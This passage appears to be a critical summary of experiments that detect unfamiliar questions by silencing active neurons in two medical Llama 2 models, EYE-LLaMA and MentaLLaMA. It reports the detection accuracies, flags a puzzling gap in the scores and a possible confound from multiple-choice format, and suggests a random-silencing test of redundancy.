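The experiments used two medical models built on Llama 2, EYE-LLaMA for eye medicine and MentaLLaMA for mental health. For each question, the method silenced the most active neurons in a layer, adding five at a time up to 30, until another language model judged that the answer had changed. The method did this separately in three layers and combined the results into one score.

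The combined score ranked a question from outside the model's field as more unusual than a familiar one 83 to 91 percent of the time for EYE-LLaMA and 95 to 96 percent of the time for MentaLLaMA. Guessing would give 50 percent.

The number of silenced neurons was much less informative by itself. The raw score from a single layer gave figures of only 48 to 58 percent for EYE-LLaMA and 69 to 73 percent for MentaLLaMA. Comparing a layer's score with its scores on familiar questions raised one of EYE-LLaMA's figures from 53 to 77 percent. This is puzzling because the comparison shouldn't change the order of the questions, apart from ties. The difference may come from how the method handled questions whose answers never changed.

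Answers to multiple-choice questions changed more easily, and one of the two sets of outside questions was entirely multiple-choice. For that set, the method may partly have detected the format instead of the unfamiliar subject.

The results are weak evidence for redundancy, because the answers were quite fragile. In EYE-LLaMA, silencing at most 30 neurons, less than 1 percent of a layer in a model of this kind, changed 91 percent of the answers to familiar questions when the neurons were in layer 7, 74 percent in layer 15 and 56 percent in layer 22.

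That doesn't rule out redundancy either, because the method silenced the most active neurons. If several neurons carry copies of a feature, they are all active when the feature is present, so the method may silence them together. A better test would silence random neurons, as dropout does, in models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout, such as the ones Liu and colleagues released.
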